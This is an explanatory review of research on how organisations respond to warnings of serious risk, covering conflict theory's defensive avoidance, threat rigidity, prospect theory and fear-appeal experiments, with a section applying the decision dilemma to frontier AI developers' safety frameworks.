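# How organisations respond to warnings of serious risk: careful revision of strategy or defensive avoidance

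## What counts as a warning, and what counts as responding to it

Organisations often learn well in advance that their present course may end in serious harm. Some then search for alternatives and weigh them, while others put the matter off, hand it to someone else or exaggerate the merits of what they are already doing. Psychologists and management researchers have spent decades trying to explain why organisations respond so differently.

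For *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team* (2002), Hodgkinson and Wright interviewed the nine senior managers of a company known in the literature as Beta Co before a planning workshop. Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues later printed extracts from the interviews in *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (2008). One manager said that if the company went on as it was, "in 10 years from now we won't be here". Another saw "no real rush to adapt", since the main product would still have a healthy market in five to ten years. The first manager also thought that the board, not the management team, had to decide what to do. The managers were plainly aware of the warning and could put it into words, but the company kept its old strategy after the workshop.

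### The basic terms

A *signalled threat* is information that decision-makers' present course carries a serious risk, which reaches them before the harm has fully occurred. For example, a cardiologist might tell a 50-year-old man that his arteries are narrowing.

*Strategic inertia* means keeping a strategy after the conditions that justified it have changed. Perini, Carneiro and Miller (2024), in *Strategic inertia and renewal*, use the term more narrowly, for a top team's failure to reorient a firm when external changes have made its position unfit for the future. The broader definition is safer because the narrower one can be applied only after deciding that the strategy has become unfit, which is usually what the managers are arguing about.

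A *decision dilemma* is a choice in which staying on course and changing course both look seriously risky. For example, an operation might kill a patient, but so might going without it. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann built a theory of decision-making around such dilemmas in 1977, and most of the vocabulary here comes from them. According to Wright and colleagues' summary of the theory, a person in a dilemma hesitates, wavers and feels acute distress whenever the decision comes up.

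*Vigilance* means searching carefully for information and alternatives, and weighing them without bias before choosing. For example, a patient offered an operation gets a second opinion and asks what happens to people who have it and people who refuse it before he decides. The term describes only the process of deciding, so a patient can be vigilant and still die in surgery.

*Defensive avoidance* is lowering the stress of a dilemma by not facing it. It takes three forms:

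- *Procrastination* is putting the decision off. The patient will think about it after the summer.
- *Buck-passing* is shifting responsibility for the decision to someone else. He tells his wife to settle it with the surgeon.
- *Bolstering* is exaggerating the benefits of the present course and playing down its dangers. He tells his friends that he has never felt fitter and that surgeons always want to operate.

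In Janis and Mann's theory, people's response depends on how risky each option looks, whether it seems possible to find a better one, and whether there is time to look for it.

These terms describe what goes on in a person. *Decision-Making Styles, Prosociality, and Behavioral Difficulties in Adolescent Offenders* (2025) describes a 22-item questionnaire for them, the Melbourne Decision-Making Questionnaire. Respondents say, for instance, whether they like to gather a good amount of information before deciding, and whether they let someone else decide when they can. The questionnaire has no scale for bolstering, perhaps because few people would admit to exaggerating.

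A company has no stress to reduce, so calling its conduct defensive avoidance is a claim about the people who make its decisions. The conduct alone is rarely enough to establish whether that claim is true. When Wright and colleagues sorted managers' remarks under Janis and Mann's headings, they counted a delay or a shift of responsibility whether it came from the individual speaking or from the wider organisation. They also called their interpretation "necessarily subjective".

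### Why a strategy decision differs from an emergency

Organisations making decisions about strategy usually have none of the advantages that people have when a fire alarm rings in an office. Everyone knows what the alarm means, the harm is minutes away, leaving the building takes an afternoon at most, and nobody needs a committee's agreement to leave.

*Facing ambiguous threats* (Roberto, Bohmer and Edmondson, 2006) examines signs that may or may not foretell a catastrophe. In its main case, a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* seconds into its launch in 2003. Engineers and managers could read the strike as a danger to the flight or as a maintenance job to finish before the next one. Participants in a Harvard Medical School workshop on the case seemed to conclude that the NASA team's working environment had strengthened a natural tendency to play down such a threat.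 The paper also describes how the drug company Merck played down early, unclear data linking its painkiller Vioxx to heart risks. Ambiguous signals are so hard to act on because, as in both these cases, someone could give an honest reason for waiting.

Warnings are harder to deal with when the threat develops slowly. Crisis researchers distinguish fast-burning crises, which have a clear beginning and end, from slow-burning or "creeping" ones. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space, is foreshadowed by earlier incidents, receives varying amounts of attention and gets an insufficient response from the authorities. One of its examples is Dutch organised crime. Experts had warned for years about its violence and its hold on public institutions, but politicians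 did not make it a priority. In September 2019, gunmen killed a lawyer who was representing a witness against a gang leader, and the next day politicians professed shock and called for a broad response. As Boin and colleagues point out, a slow threat gives the authorities time to act. That time helps only if the authorities realise it is running out.

Changing a strategy is also expensive, and the costs come early. Wright and colleagues list, from earlier research, the direct costs of change, the sales a new product takes from an old one, and the vested interests a new direction would upset. The benefit of heeding a warning comes later and is hard to see, because a manager who spends heavily and averts a disaster may never be able to prove that it was coming.

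Finally, many people share the decision. Perini and colleagues review research that treats an organisation's goals as the product of a coalition, whose members tend to resist moves that threaten their own position. Sharing also makes buck-passing easy, because there is always somebody else to pass the decision to. Beta Co's managers could pass it to their board, and a board can wait for its managers to make a proposal.

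Emergency decisions and strategic decisions overlap. *Columbia*'s managers had an ambiguous signal and only about two weeks before the shuttle's re-entry. Governments faced a threat from Covid-19 that grew slowly at first and then quickly. Research on emergencies is therefore relevant to strategy, though findings about people who have minutes to act may not hold for people who have years.

### Noticing, revising and revising well

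When people say after a disaster that the leaders "ignored the warnings", they may mean that the leaders never took the warnings in, understood them but changed nothing, or understood them but changed the wrong thing. These failures have different remedies, so it matters which one happened.

People must notice a warning before they can respond to it, but it isn't always clear whether they have noticed. In Harvard Gazette's *Seeing what leaders miss* (2014), Max Bazerman, a Harvard professor who studies how leaders miss things, describes a failure of his own. He was about to testify as an expert for the US government in a lawsuit against the tobacco industry when he felt pressure from the government's side to weaken his written testimony. This unsettled him, but he was busy and unsure what it meant, so he did nothing. Six weeks later he read that another expert in the case had reported similar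 pressure, and he realised that he might have encountered witness tampering. Bazerman thinks such cases often fall somewhere between failing to notice and noticing but failing to act. A person can be dimly aware of a problem and choose not to look further, partly because looking would create an obligation.

An organisation can notice a warning and still not revise its strategy. West reports in *Best In Brief* that Bazerman and Michael Watkins divide the work of averting a foreseeable disaster into recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. An organisation can stall at any of these stages. Perini and colleagues asked why top teams that recognise an external change may still leave their strategy alone, and compared two large companies that sold consumer goods in Brazil through individual resellers. Both faced the same problems as shoppers moved online, ordinary retailers took up direct selling,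 and resellers left for formal jobs. One company commissioned a twenty-year forecast of the industry and began to diversify its sales channels in 2011. The other did not adapt promptly or sufficiently. The researchers attribute the difference to several causes acting together, and found that a similar cause, such as pride in past success, could lead the two companies in different directions.

Revising a strategy means changing what the organisation does, including its spending, products or timetable. A statement of concern, a new committee or a commissioned study may lead to a revision, but is not itself a revision.

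To revise a strategy well, decision-makers have to search for alternatives, weigh them fairly, and make a change that addresses the danger they were warned about. A heart patient who checks into a juice clinic the day after his diagnosis has revised his strategy quickly, but not well. Organisations can make the same mistake. Boin and colleagues describe authorities that deal effectively with one symptom of a growing threat, after which attention fades and the threat regains strength. A revision should be judged by what people could have known when they made it, not by the outcome alone, because outcomes also depend on luck.

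By the same test, keeping the strategy can be the right response to a warning. Some warnings are false. Others are true, but the available alternatives are riskier. Wright and colleagues, who criticise inertia, grant that in simple and calm environments it lets managers concentrate on what matters and avoid costly mistakes from abandoning a working strategy without enough thought. An unchanged strategy is therefore weak evidence of avoidance, and so is a company's defence of it, since the company may be correct. Delay is also weak evidence, since a board that waits three months for a test result, and has said what it will do with each possible result, is not procrastinating. Handing a decision to a regulator who has better information and the power to act is not necessarily buck-passing either.

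The cases differ in what the organisation did in the meantime. Its people may have looked for information that could have counted against the current strategy, set a date for a decision, named someone to make it, or written down what would change their minds. Outsiders can sometimes find out whether any of this happened from minutes, interviews or published reasons. Often they cannot, and then they can say only that the organisation kept its strategy for unknown reasons.

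### Why the question arises for AI developers

A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. California's legal definition, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute puts heavier duties on those with yearly revenues above $500 million. New York and Illinois use the same computing threshold, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

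A *frontier safety framework* is such a company's written policy on which safeguards each model capability or risk requires. It typically names a capability, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, and lists the protections required once a model has it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these "if-then commitments". Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting development in eight of them. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, review it every year and publicly explain any material change within 30 days.

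These companies produce warnings about their own products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that during 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model past a threshold. Companies write frameworks to try to settle their response before a warning comes, when stress is lower. But a company can also rewrite its own framework, and it has competitors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a coordination problem in which one company's safety measures do less good if the others do not adopt comparable ones. A developer that slows down alone may therefore fall behind and still face the same danger from a rival's model. Both continuing and stopping look risky, which makes this a decision dilemma in Janis and Mann's sense.

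### The kinds of evidence and what each can show

Laboratory experiments provide the best evidence on causes. If an experimenter threatens only one of two similar groups, the threat explains the difference in how they decide. But the participants stand to lose far less than a board does. Statistical and archival studies follow real firms and governments, sometimes for decades, and can show how common a pattern is. They seldom reveal what decision-makers were thinking, and organisations under threat tend to differ from others in ways besides the threat itself.

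Cases of *scenario planning*, in which managers build several plausible futures and test their strategy against each, show managers' reasoning more directly, because researchers can record what they say before and after the exercise. The cases are few, and the researcher who interprets a workshop has sometimes also run it. Hodgkinson and Wright complained that popular management writing made such techniques look always successful while failures went undocumented, so the published record probably overstates their success. Relying on memory is another problem. Perini and colleagues interviewed executives in 2020 and 2021 about events going back to 2009, and concede that retrospective accounts are second best to observing events as they happen.

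Experiments on scenario planning and other decision aids can test whether a technique changes people's judgements, but this does not show that it changes what an organisation does. Government exercises, in which officials rehearse a disaster, provide something rarer, a dated, written warning. If the disaster later happens, anyone with access to the records can compare the exercise's findings with what the government did between the exercise and the disaster.

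The evidence on AI developers is more recent and mostly public. It consists of their written policies, the decisions they have announced, and scenario exercises about AI. The policies show what a company promised and when it changed the promise, but they are a poor guide to what it will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of these policies and found the commitments so vague that readers could hardly predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers then used would have scored 54%, three times the median. Little of this evidence shows how developers make decisions internally, so much of what anyone can say about their reasoning is inferred from how other organisations have behaved.

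## Theories of how threat changes decisions

Janis and Mann based their conflict theory (1977) on studies of how people react to warnings of floods, tornadoes, air raids and severe illness, as Tait explains in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress* (1986). They proposed that the same model fits any decision whose possible consequences worry the person making it. They argued that people think carefully under moderate stress. Under very little stress, people don't bother to look for alternatives, and under a great deal of stress, they either stop looking at the problem or search in a panic.

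### The four questions in conflict theory

In conflict theory, a person's response to a warning depends on how they answer four questions, taken in order. Wright and colleagues reworded the questions for strategy decisions:

1. *Are the risks serious if we don't change strategy?* If people think not, the result is *unconflicted adherence*. They stay on course, feel little stress and hardly look for information.
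2. *Are the risks serious if we do change?* If people think not, the result is *unconflicted change*. They switch to the obvious alternative, again with little stress, and without examining it closely.
3. *Is it realistic to hope for a better solution?* If people think not, the result is defensive avoidance. Their stress is high at first, then falls as they procrastinate, pass the buck or bolster.
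4. *Is there enough time to search and deliberate?* If people think not, the result is *hypervigilance*, a hurried and disordered search under severe stress. They tend to grab the first option that seems to offer an escape. If they think there is enough time, the result is vigilance, with moderate stress.

A person need only answer "maybe" to move on to the next question. The answers are beliefs that can be wrong, and people may not know they have given them. Wright and colleagues interpret the theory to mean that the coping patterns start automatically and that managers don't recognise them in themselves.

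Janis and Mann also assumed that the stress a warning causes grows with the number and importance of the goals a person expects to miss, and with the person's commitment to the present course. Managers of a company that has just built a factory for its old product should therefore find the same warning more stressful than managers of a company whose factory is due for closure.

Defensive avoidance is difficult to study because it can remove the worry that prompted it. Wright and colleagues argue that managers who keep playing down a threat can come to see it as minor, and so end up in unconflicted adherence, where they carry on because they see no serious risk in doing so. A researcher who interviews them a year after the warning may find them calm and be unable to tell whether they were ever worried.

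### One warning, five responses

Suppose a profitable company gets most of its revenue from selling coin-operated parking meters. A consultant reports that drivers are starting to pay by phone and that cities may stop buying meters within five years. The directors believe that both staying with meters and moving into software are risky, but they think a good option probably exists and that they have time to find it. Conflict theory predicts that the directors will respond with vigilance by asking cities what they plan to buy, estimating the cost of several options, trying one in a small town and working out what to do if the trial fails.

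Now suppose the directors think they have no time, because their biggest customer will choose its next supplier in six weeks. They still believe a good option exists, so the theory predicts hypervigilance, in which they rush to buy the first software firm that returns their call.

If the directors have time but no hope of finding a better option, perhaps because they once tried software and lost money, the theory predicts defensive avoidance. They may wait for next year's sales figures, tell the parent company that the decision belongs to it, or remind each other that a meter doesn't depend on a driver's phone battery.

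If managers think that changing is safe, perhaps because a well-known firm has offered to license them a payment app for a small fee, they will probably sign quickly and with little checking. This is called unconflicted change, and it can go badly wrong if the app doesn't work.

Finally, if the directors see no serious risk in staying, because they think cities replace street equipment too slowly for the forecast to be right, they file the report and carry on.

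The consultant wrote the same report each time. If the directors have no hope of a better option, a second, more frightening report should make matters worse, because it adds stress without giving them hope. An account of how another meter company survived would help more.

### Four rival explanations

#### Threat rigidity

*Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) proposed that threats make individuals, groups and organisations rigid. *Changes in the work environment for creativity* (Amabile and Conti, 1999) defines a threat as an external event or circumstance in which people perceive impending harm to their vital interests. In the 1981 theory, people under threat take in less information, from fewer sources, and control passes to fewer people, higher in the hierarchy. Both changes push the organisation towards whatever it already does best.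 The meter company's chief executive would take charge of the problem, stop asking the regional offices for their views, and try to sell more meters.

Staw and colleagues predict that a group will unite behind its leaders and ignore dissent if it blames an outside cause and thinks it can win. If it blames its own failings or expects to lose, they predict that dissent will appear, the leaders' position will weaken and control will loosen. They also think rigidity can help, because a familiar response may be the right one when conditions change only a little. Rigidity becomes dangerous when conditions change so much that past experience no longer applies.

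The theory became popular, but researchers have not always applied it faithfully. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed four decades of work and concluded that researchers still need to clarify which threats produce rigidity.

#### The behavioural theory of the firm

Richard Cyert and James March set out the behavioural theory of the firm in 1963. In this theory, managers compare results with a target, such as last year's profit or a competitor's. They leave things alone until results fall short of the target, then search for a solution.

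A forecast does not count as a shortfall, and the meter company is still profitable, so under the theory its managers have no reason to search until sales drop. By then they may have used up most of the five years. This can happen without anyone feeling stress. The theory also suggests setting a target for the share of revenue that comes from new products. The company might already be missing such a target, in which case the search could start now.

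The theory is weaker on what happens once the search begins. Kuusela (2017) points out that it treats a shortfall as a universal trigger for change but doesn't explain the direction of the change. Greve (2018), in *Where to Search?*, suggests several factors that might determine the direction, including who holds power in the firm and its managers' cognitive biases.

#### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to explain how individuals choose between gambles. Bromiley and Rau (2022), in *Some Problems in Using Prospect Theory to Explain Strategic Management Issues*, give a clear account of it. People judge each outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, such as their present wealth, and losses hurt more than equal gains please. Each further pound lost also hurts a little less than the one before. The value of an option is

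V = π(p₁)v(x₁) + π(p₂)v(x₂) + …

Here x is an outcome measured from the reference point, p is its probability, v(x) is how good or bad the outcome feels, and π(p) is the weight people give that probability.

Suppose, for illustration, that a gain of £x million feels like √x, a loss of £x million feels like −2√x, and the weights equal the probabilities. A certain loss of £4 million then has a value of −2√4 = −4, while an even chance of losing £8 million or nothing has a value of ½ × (−2√8), or about −2.8. Both options lose £4 million on average, but the gamble feels less bad, so people who face losses tend to take risks.

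Many management researchers have concluded that struggling firms will act boldly, but prospect theory predicts this only when the bold option is the gamble. If the meter company's directors think that meters guarantee a slow decline, software is the gamble, and the theory predicts that they will choose it. If they think that leaving meters means a certain write-off now, while staying could avoid that loss if the consultant is wrong, then staying is the gamble, and the theory predicts inertia.

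Bromiley and Rau argue for other reasons that the theory makes no simple general prediction about firms. People may avoid an option that could produce either a gain or a loss. With the numbers above, an even chance of gaining or losing £4 million has a value of ½ × 2 + ½ × (−4) = −1, so a person would rather do nothing. Kahneman and Tversky also designed the theory for simple choices with stated probabilities, which managers seldom have.

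#### The extended parallel process model

Public health campaigns often try to frighten people into changing their behaviour, and sometimes this backfires. Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, developed the extended parallel process model to explain why, building partly on earlier work by Janis. In this model, a person who hears a warning judges how serious the threat is, whether a response would work, and whether they could carry it out. If the threat seems trivial, they ignore it. If it seems serious, they try to control the danger when they trust the response, and otherwise try to control their fear.

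*The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (2021), a paper on Covid-19 messages, describes how people commonly control fear by avoiding the message, for example by changing the channel, or by criticising the message or its source. The meter company's directors might stop inviting the consultant to meetings, or tell each other that consultants always predict a revolution.

This model closely resembles conflict theory, because in both, a frightened person who sees no way out avoids the problem. In Witte's model, however, the warning usually comes with a recommended response, such as a vaccine, and the person only has to decide whether to trust it. In conflict theory, people have to find the response themselves, which is closer to a board's position.

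### Where the theories disagree

The table applies each theory to the profitable meter company on the day the consultant's report arrives.

| Theory | What determines the response | Prediction for the meter company | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict theory | Beliefs about risk, hope and time | Careful search if the directors have both hope and time, avoidance if they have no hope | Worried directors who see no better option search carefully anyway |
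| Threat rigidity | A threat to vital interests, and whom people blame for it | Fewer sources of information, tighter control, more effort on meters | Directors who blame an outside cause and expect to win consult more widely than before |
| Behavioural theory of the firm | Results compared with targets | No search until results fall below target | A serious search starts while results are still on target |
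| Prospect theory | The reference point, and which option is the gamble | If every option looks like a loss, the directors take the gamble | Directors choose a certain loss over a gamble with the same average loss |
| Extended parallel process model | Fear compared with trust in a response | Action if the directors trust a remedy, dismissal of the report if they don't | Frightened directors with no remedy accept the report and investigate |

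The theories disagree most usefully about whether hope helps an organisation face a threat. Conflict theory and Witte's model both predict that a board will confront the problem more directly if the warning comes with good evidence that a workable alternative exists. Threat rigidity theory gives less reason to expect this. Staw and colleagues argue that groups shut out dissent when they blame outsiders for the threat and expect to beat it. The theories may be describing different kinds of hope, since a board can expect to beat the threat with its old product or with a new one. A researcher would need to ask the directors which they had in mind.

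Conflict theory and the behavioural theory of the firm both allow for a careful search, but only conflict theory predicts that one will begin while profits are healthy. Researchers could test the theories against each other by using dated minutes and budgets to find out when a search began.

A decision that moves up the hierarchy is harder to interpret. Senior people may have taken it over, as in threat rigidity, or junior people may have handed it up, as in buck-passing. The organisation chart looks the same in both cases, so an outsider would have to find out who initiated the change.

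Threat rigidity predicts familiar responses to threat and prospect theory predicts risky ones, but George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, suggest that each theory fits a different kind of threat. Prospect theory applies when people might lose resources, such as money, and have some idea of the odds. Threat rigidity applies when people face a loss of control and can't tell what their actions will lead to. On this view, the meter company's directors would try something new if they saw the warning as a matter of lost sales, but would fall back on what they knew if they felt that phone companies now ran their industry. Managers' ratings of the two kinds of threat correlate at only about 0.50 to 0.56 in the studies that George and colleagues cite, so researchers could measure each kind separately before a decision and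 see which one predicts it.

George and colleagues argue that when directors don't know which kind of threat they face, they respond with both change and rigidity, and keep symbolic actions separate from substantive ones. The meter company might open a well-publicised innovation laboratory but go on spending nearly all its budget on meters. Someone who read only its press releases would then think it had changed far more than its accounts showed.

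These tests work least well in the cases that matter most, when uncertainty and possible losses are extreme. George and colleagues note that prospect theory's predictions then come to resemble those of threat rigidity. More than one process may also be at work. *Prospect Theory, Behavioral Theory, and the Threat-Rigidity Thesis* examined companies deciding whether to sell businesses they had bought, and found that no single theory explained their decisions.

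### Objections to conflict theory

#### It can explain anything afterwards

Someone who knows that a company failed can nearly always find a delay, a referral or an optimistic remark in its records and call it defensive avoidance. If the company searched hard, they can call that vigilance, or hypervigilance if the search went badly. Much of Janis and Mann's own evidence has this weakness. Tait describes it as mainly after-the-fact analyses, including one of Admiral Kimmel's failure at Pearl Harbor. Tait also found the behaviour in the four defective patterns too similar to tell apart in practice, and therefore tested only whether executives had decided more or less vigilantly.

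Researchers can easily count a theory as supported when they haven't tested it, as happened in a study of 230 people who lived near Mount St Helens. The researchers interviewed them while the volcano was threatening to erupt, and expected those who lived closer to see more risk and respond differently. Everyone saw about the same risk, so the researchers could not carry out the test. They still concluded that the theory had passed, because people seemed worried and were looking for information. Tait rightly rejected that conclusion.

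Defenders can reply that the theory's predictions could be proved wrong if researchers measure people's beliefs first. *Coping with serious threat*, an experiment on attitudes to the nuclear arms race, was designed to test in this way whether losing hope leads to avoidance.

Tait tested the claim about stress with executives from 263 manufacturing companies that had recently opened or expanded plants or were planning to. If Janis and Mann were right, executives under moderate stress should have decided most carefully. Only one of Tait's four measures of care, the number of alternatives considered, showed that pattern, and only weakly. Two others rose steadily with stress, and one was unrelated to it. A defender could reply that choosing a factory site never becomes stressful enough to cause avoidance. That may be true, but critics already complain that defenders rescue the theory after each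 bad result. Tait's result should lower confidence in the theory's account of stress, at least for ordinary business decisions. It has less bearing on the four questions, because Tait did not test them directly.

#### It moves from a person to an organisation

In a 1980 review of Janis and Mann's book, Ramon Aldag doubted that it applied to organisations. The book's best evidence came from people awaiting surgery, fleeing fires or resisting the draft, who were under far more stress than most executives. Janis and Mann had argued that the same questions come up whenever a decision-maker sees at least one mildly worrying consequence, but they called this a working assumption.

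A board decides as a group, so one director's stress cannot fully explain its decisions. Janis and Mann tried to connect the two with *groupthink*, "a collective pattern of defensive avoidance" in which the members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop weighing alternatives realistically. Chapman (2006), in *Anxiety and defective decision making*, explains that anxiety about a task gives everyone in the group a motive to reduce that anxiety, and they do so through shared psychological defences.

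The groupthink theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, found that early support came almost entirely from retrospective case studies. They quote two researchers who found many signs of groupthink in the official report on the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Those researchers admitted that, without a comparison group, the flaws they found might fit "any theory of poor decision making".

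Conflict theory, like most of its rivals, is difficult to apply to organisations. Only the behavioural theory of the firm started from organisations. Prospect theory began as a theory of individual choice, and Staw and colleagues acknowledged that "threat" did not have the same meaning in all the studies they combined. Conflict theory is safest as an explanation of how particular directors behaved, supported by evidence that those directors controlled the decision.

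#### Incentives and politics may be enough

The meter company's sales director may earn a bonus on this year's meters, its factory manager may run the only plant that would close, and its chief executive may retire in three years. All of them could understand the warning and vote to carry on without feeling anxious. Wright and colleagues draw on Richard Rumelt's work for their list of the costs and vested interests that hold firms back. Rumelt also blames a lack of vision or of the necessary skills.

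Managers can also miss a threat because they misunderstand their industry. Wright and colleagues describe a study of Scottish knitwear firms. The firms made less than 5% of the world's knitwear, but when researchers asked their managers to name serious competitors, the managers named almost none outside Scotland. A threat from abroad could have grown for years without causing them any stress.

Wright and colleagues present stress as only one cause of inertia, so these examples don't refute them. Managers' private behaviour could help separate the explanations. A manager who defends meters for the sake of a bonus still has good reason to learn the truth, for example to judge when to look for another job, whereas one who is avoiding a painful dilemma is likely to avoid the information even in private. This test is imperfect, since a calculating manager may also prefer not to know. Changing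 the incentives would be a stronger test. If the company tied bonuses to revenue in five years' time and the directors promptly began to search, the old incentives were probably the obstacle.

### Telling avoidance from justified persistence

Someone can judge how carefully an organisation decided to stay on course without settling these disputes. Janis and Mann used seven criteria to define vigilance, which Tait reprints. They thought of each criterion as a scale, perhaps from zero to ten, so a decision can be more or less vigilant.

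These four questions are about things that leave evidence. The first three come from Janis and Mann's criteria, and the fourth is added to guard against hindsight bias.

1. *Did they look for alternatives?* The meter company should have costed options that somebody could seriously have chosen. One real option presented alongside two absurd ones doesn't count.
2. *Did they examine evidence against staying?* Somebody should have gone looking for facts that could have embarrassed the current strategy, for instance by asking cities that had stopped buying meters why they stopped. Beta Co's managers did poorly here, since one admitted that they didn't know enough about their main customers' real aims.
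3. *Did they make contingency plans?* People who keep a strategy because the alternatives are worse should still know that it may fail. Aldag and Fuller list the absence of contingency plans among the defects linked to groupthink, in which members are too confident to consider what may go wrong.
4. *Did they state in advance what would make them change course?* "We will monitor the market" is too vague to count. "If three of our ten largest customers stop ordering before next June, we will license a payment app" does count, because anyone can later check whether it happened and what the company did.

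Suppose two meter companies both decide to keep making meters. The first has interviewed its customers, rejected two software deals because they cost too much, set money aside for a third and written down the level of orders at which it will sign. The second has asked for a further report in the autumn. If phone payments then spread faster than either expected, both companies will have been wrong, even though the first chose carefully and the second did not.

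The test should give little weight to a search that began after the decision, because directors who have already made up their minds can commission a study to defend their choice. The effort should also suit the warning, which may deserve an afternoon's work if it is a vague rumour or a year's if it is a detailed forecast from a reliable source.

A company can do badly on all four questions without having practised defensive avoidance. Its directors may never have believed the warning, or a powerful shareholder may have blocked every alternative. To show avoidance, a researcher also needs evidence that the directors saw serious risks both in changing course and in not changing, and had given up hope of finding a better option. Interviews can sometimes supply that evidence.

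## Laboratory experiments on people under threat

According to conflict theory, the stress of a dilemma changes how people look for a way out of it. Psychologists have tested this in several ways.

### How threat disturbs the search for options

In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan gave 101 undergraduates decision problems to solve on a computer. Some were threatened with electric shocks they could partly control, some with shocks they could not control, and the rest were not threatened. Nobody had a time limit. Keinan looked at which answers each student considered before choosing, and in what order.

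Students threatened with shocks more often answered before considering every option, and they moved between the options less systematically. How they scanned the options was related to whether they answered correctly. Having control over the shocks made no difference.

This is good evidence that threat can impair a search, but it fits conflict theory imperfectly. In the theory, people search hurriedly because they think time is short, but these students had as long as they liked. They may have hurried for a sensible reason, since finishing the task would end the threat. A board's situation is different because ending a meeting early doesn't remove the threat from a competitor, though it may relieve the directors for a while.

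The result about control doesn't show whether hope helps. Control over a shock is different from hope of finding a better option, and the students had no obvious reason to doubt that each problem had a right answer.

Threat rigidity theory predicts that people under threat take in less information, but recordings of brain activity complicate this prediction. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reported that when volunteers faced a possible shock, activity rose in the circuits that take in visual information, while the signal weakened in those that evaluate it. Frightened people may therefore notice more but evaluate it less well. These findings do not show how a frightened director would read a market report.

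The shocks in such experiments usually have little to do with the problem people are solving. Laycock (2025) argues in *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat* that this is one reason findings in the field conflict. Laycock built a virtual world in which the threat was part of the decision. People under threat took longer to improve and scored lower in the final trials. They were also less likely than the others to keep repeating a choice, contrary to what threat rigidity would suggest, and they responded more to short-term rewards.

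In a further experiment, people had to keep learning which option was best as conditions changed. Threat again made them respond more strongly to feedback. Laycock concludes that this helps or hurts depending on the situation. If the directors of the parking-meter company reacted this way, their mistake would be changing their plan after every month's sales figures, rather than failing to change it.

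Directors are more likely to fear losing their reputation than getting a shock. Laycock also studied soldiers and civilians and found that those who worried about being judged badly were less motivated to engage with complex problems. A chief executive who wants directors to think hard about a warning may therefore do better to discuss it well away from their performance reviews.

### When the hurried procedure works better

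Keinan's measures are based on the assumption that people should look at everything, in order, before they decide. Joan Johnston, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas tested that assumption in 1997 by having people identify the contacts on a simulated naval radar screen, using one of two procedures. The vigilant procedure was to go through all the information systematically and review it before deciding. The hypervigilant procedure was to look only at the information that seemed necessary, in any order, and decide without a review. The people who used the hypervigilant procedure did better at the task.

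The likely reason is that thoroughness takes time. A radar operator who checks one aircraft a third time has less time for the next, and some of the information adds nothing to what the operator already knows. The experiment is evidence against the view that vigilance is the best way to make every decision.

This result does less to undermine the claim that panic is harmful. In conflict theory, hypervigilance is what people do when they are desperate to escape, but these participants were following a short cut they had been given. A company also decides whether to abandon its main product perhaps once in a decade, so a careful review takes little time from similar decisions. The result matters more for a crisis team with forty messages to answer before noon.

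### What frightening messages do

Most experiments on how people respond to warnings come from public health. Researchers typically show one group a frightening message, for example about smoking or HIV, and another group a milder message or none. They then compare the groups' attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

Meta-analyses combine the results of many such experiments and usually express the effect as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. If *d* is 0.3, the average person who saw the frightening message is further in the recommended direction than about 62% of the comparison group.

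*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 people and found that frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29. Messages worked better when they recommended doing something once, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than when they recommended something people had to keep doing, such as exercising (0.21). The researchers found no circumstances in which frightening people backfired.

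In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described how people react to messages that make them anxious. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that some stopped paying attention and some became hostile to the speaker. Others forgot the message, lost interest in it or played down the threat, which Janis and Feshbach called defensive avoidance. Psychologists later predicted that a very frightening message would do less good than a moderately frightening one.

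Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this prediction with 21 samples from experiments that used at least three levels of fear. High fear did about as well as moderate fear, with a difference of −0.05. The uncertainty range was −0.34 to 0.24, so high fear could still be modestly worse or better than moderate fear.

Conflict theory makes a narrower prediction, that more fear does harm when people have no hope of finding a good solution. One experiment in that comparison, by Chu in 1966, also varied how effective the remedy sounded. Going from moderate to high fear changed behaviour most, by 1.06, in the group whose remedy sounded least effective. This result goes against the theory, though it comes from a single experiment and even a weak remedy offers some hope.

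### Whether fear works without hope

In Witte's model, *response efficacy* is the belief that a remedy works, and *self-efficacy* is the belief that one can carry it out. Researchers call the two together *efficacy*. A smoker may be sure that quitting would protect his lungs but also sure that he can't quit.

One view is that fear does less good when efficacy is low. A stronger view is that it then does no good or makes people defensive. The dispute matters here because response efficacy is the closest equivalent in these experiments to conflict theory's hope of a better option.

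Tannenbaum and colleagues support the weaker view. Frightening messages had an effect of 0.43 when they included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when they did not.

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) applied a stricter standard, including only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect of 0.31. Efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high, with an effect of 0.71, so telling people about a remedy did little unless they were worried.

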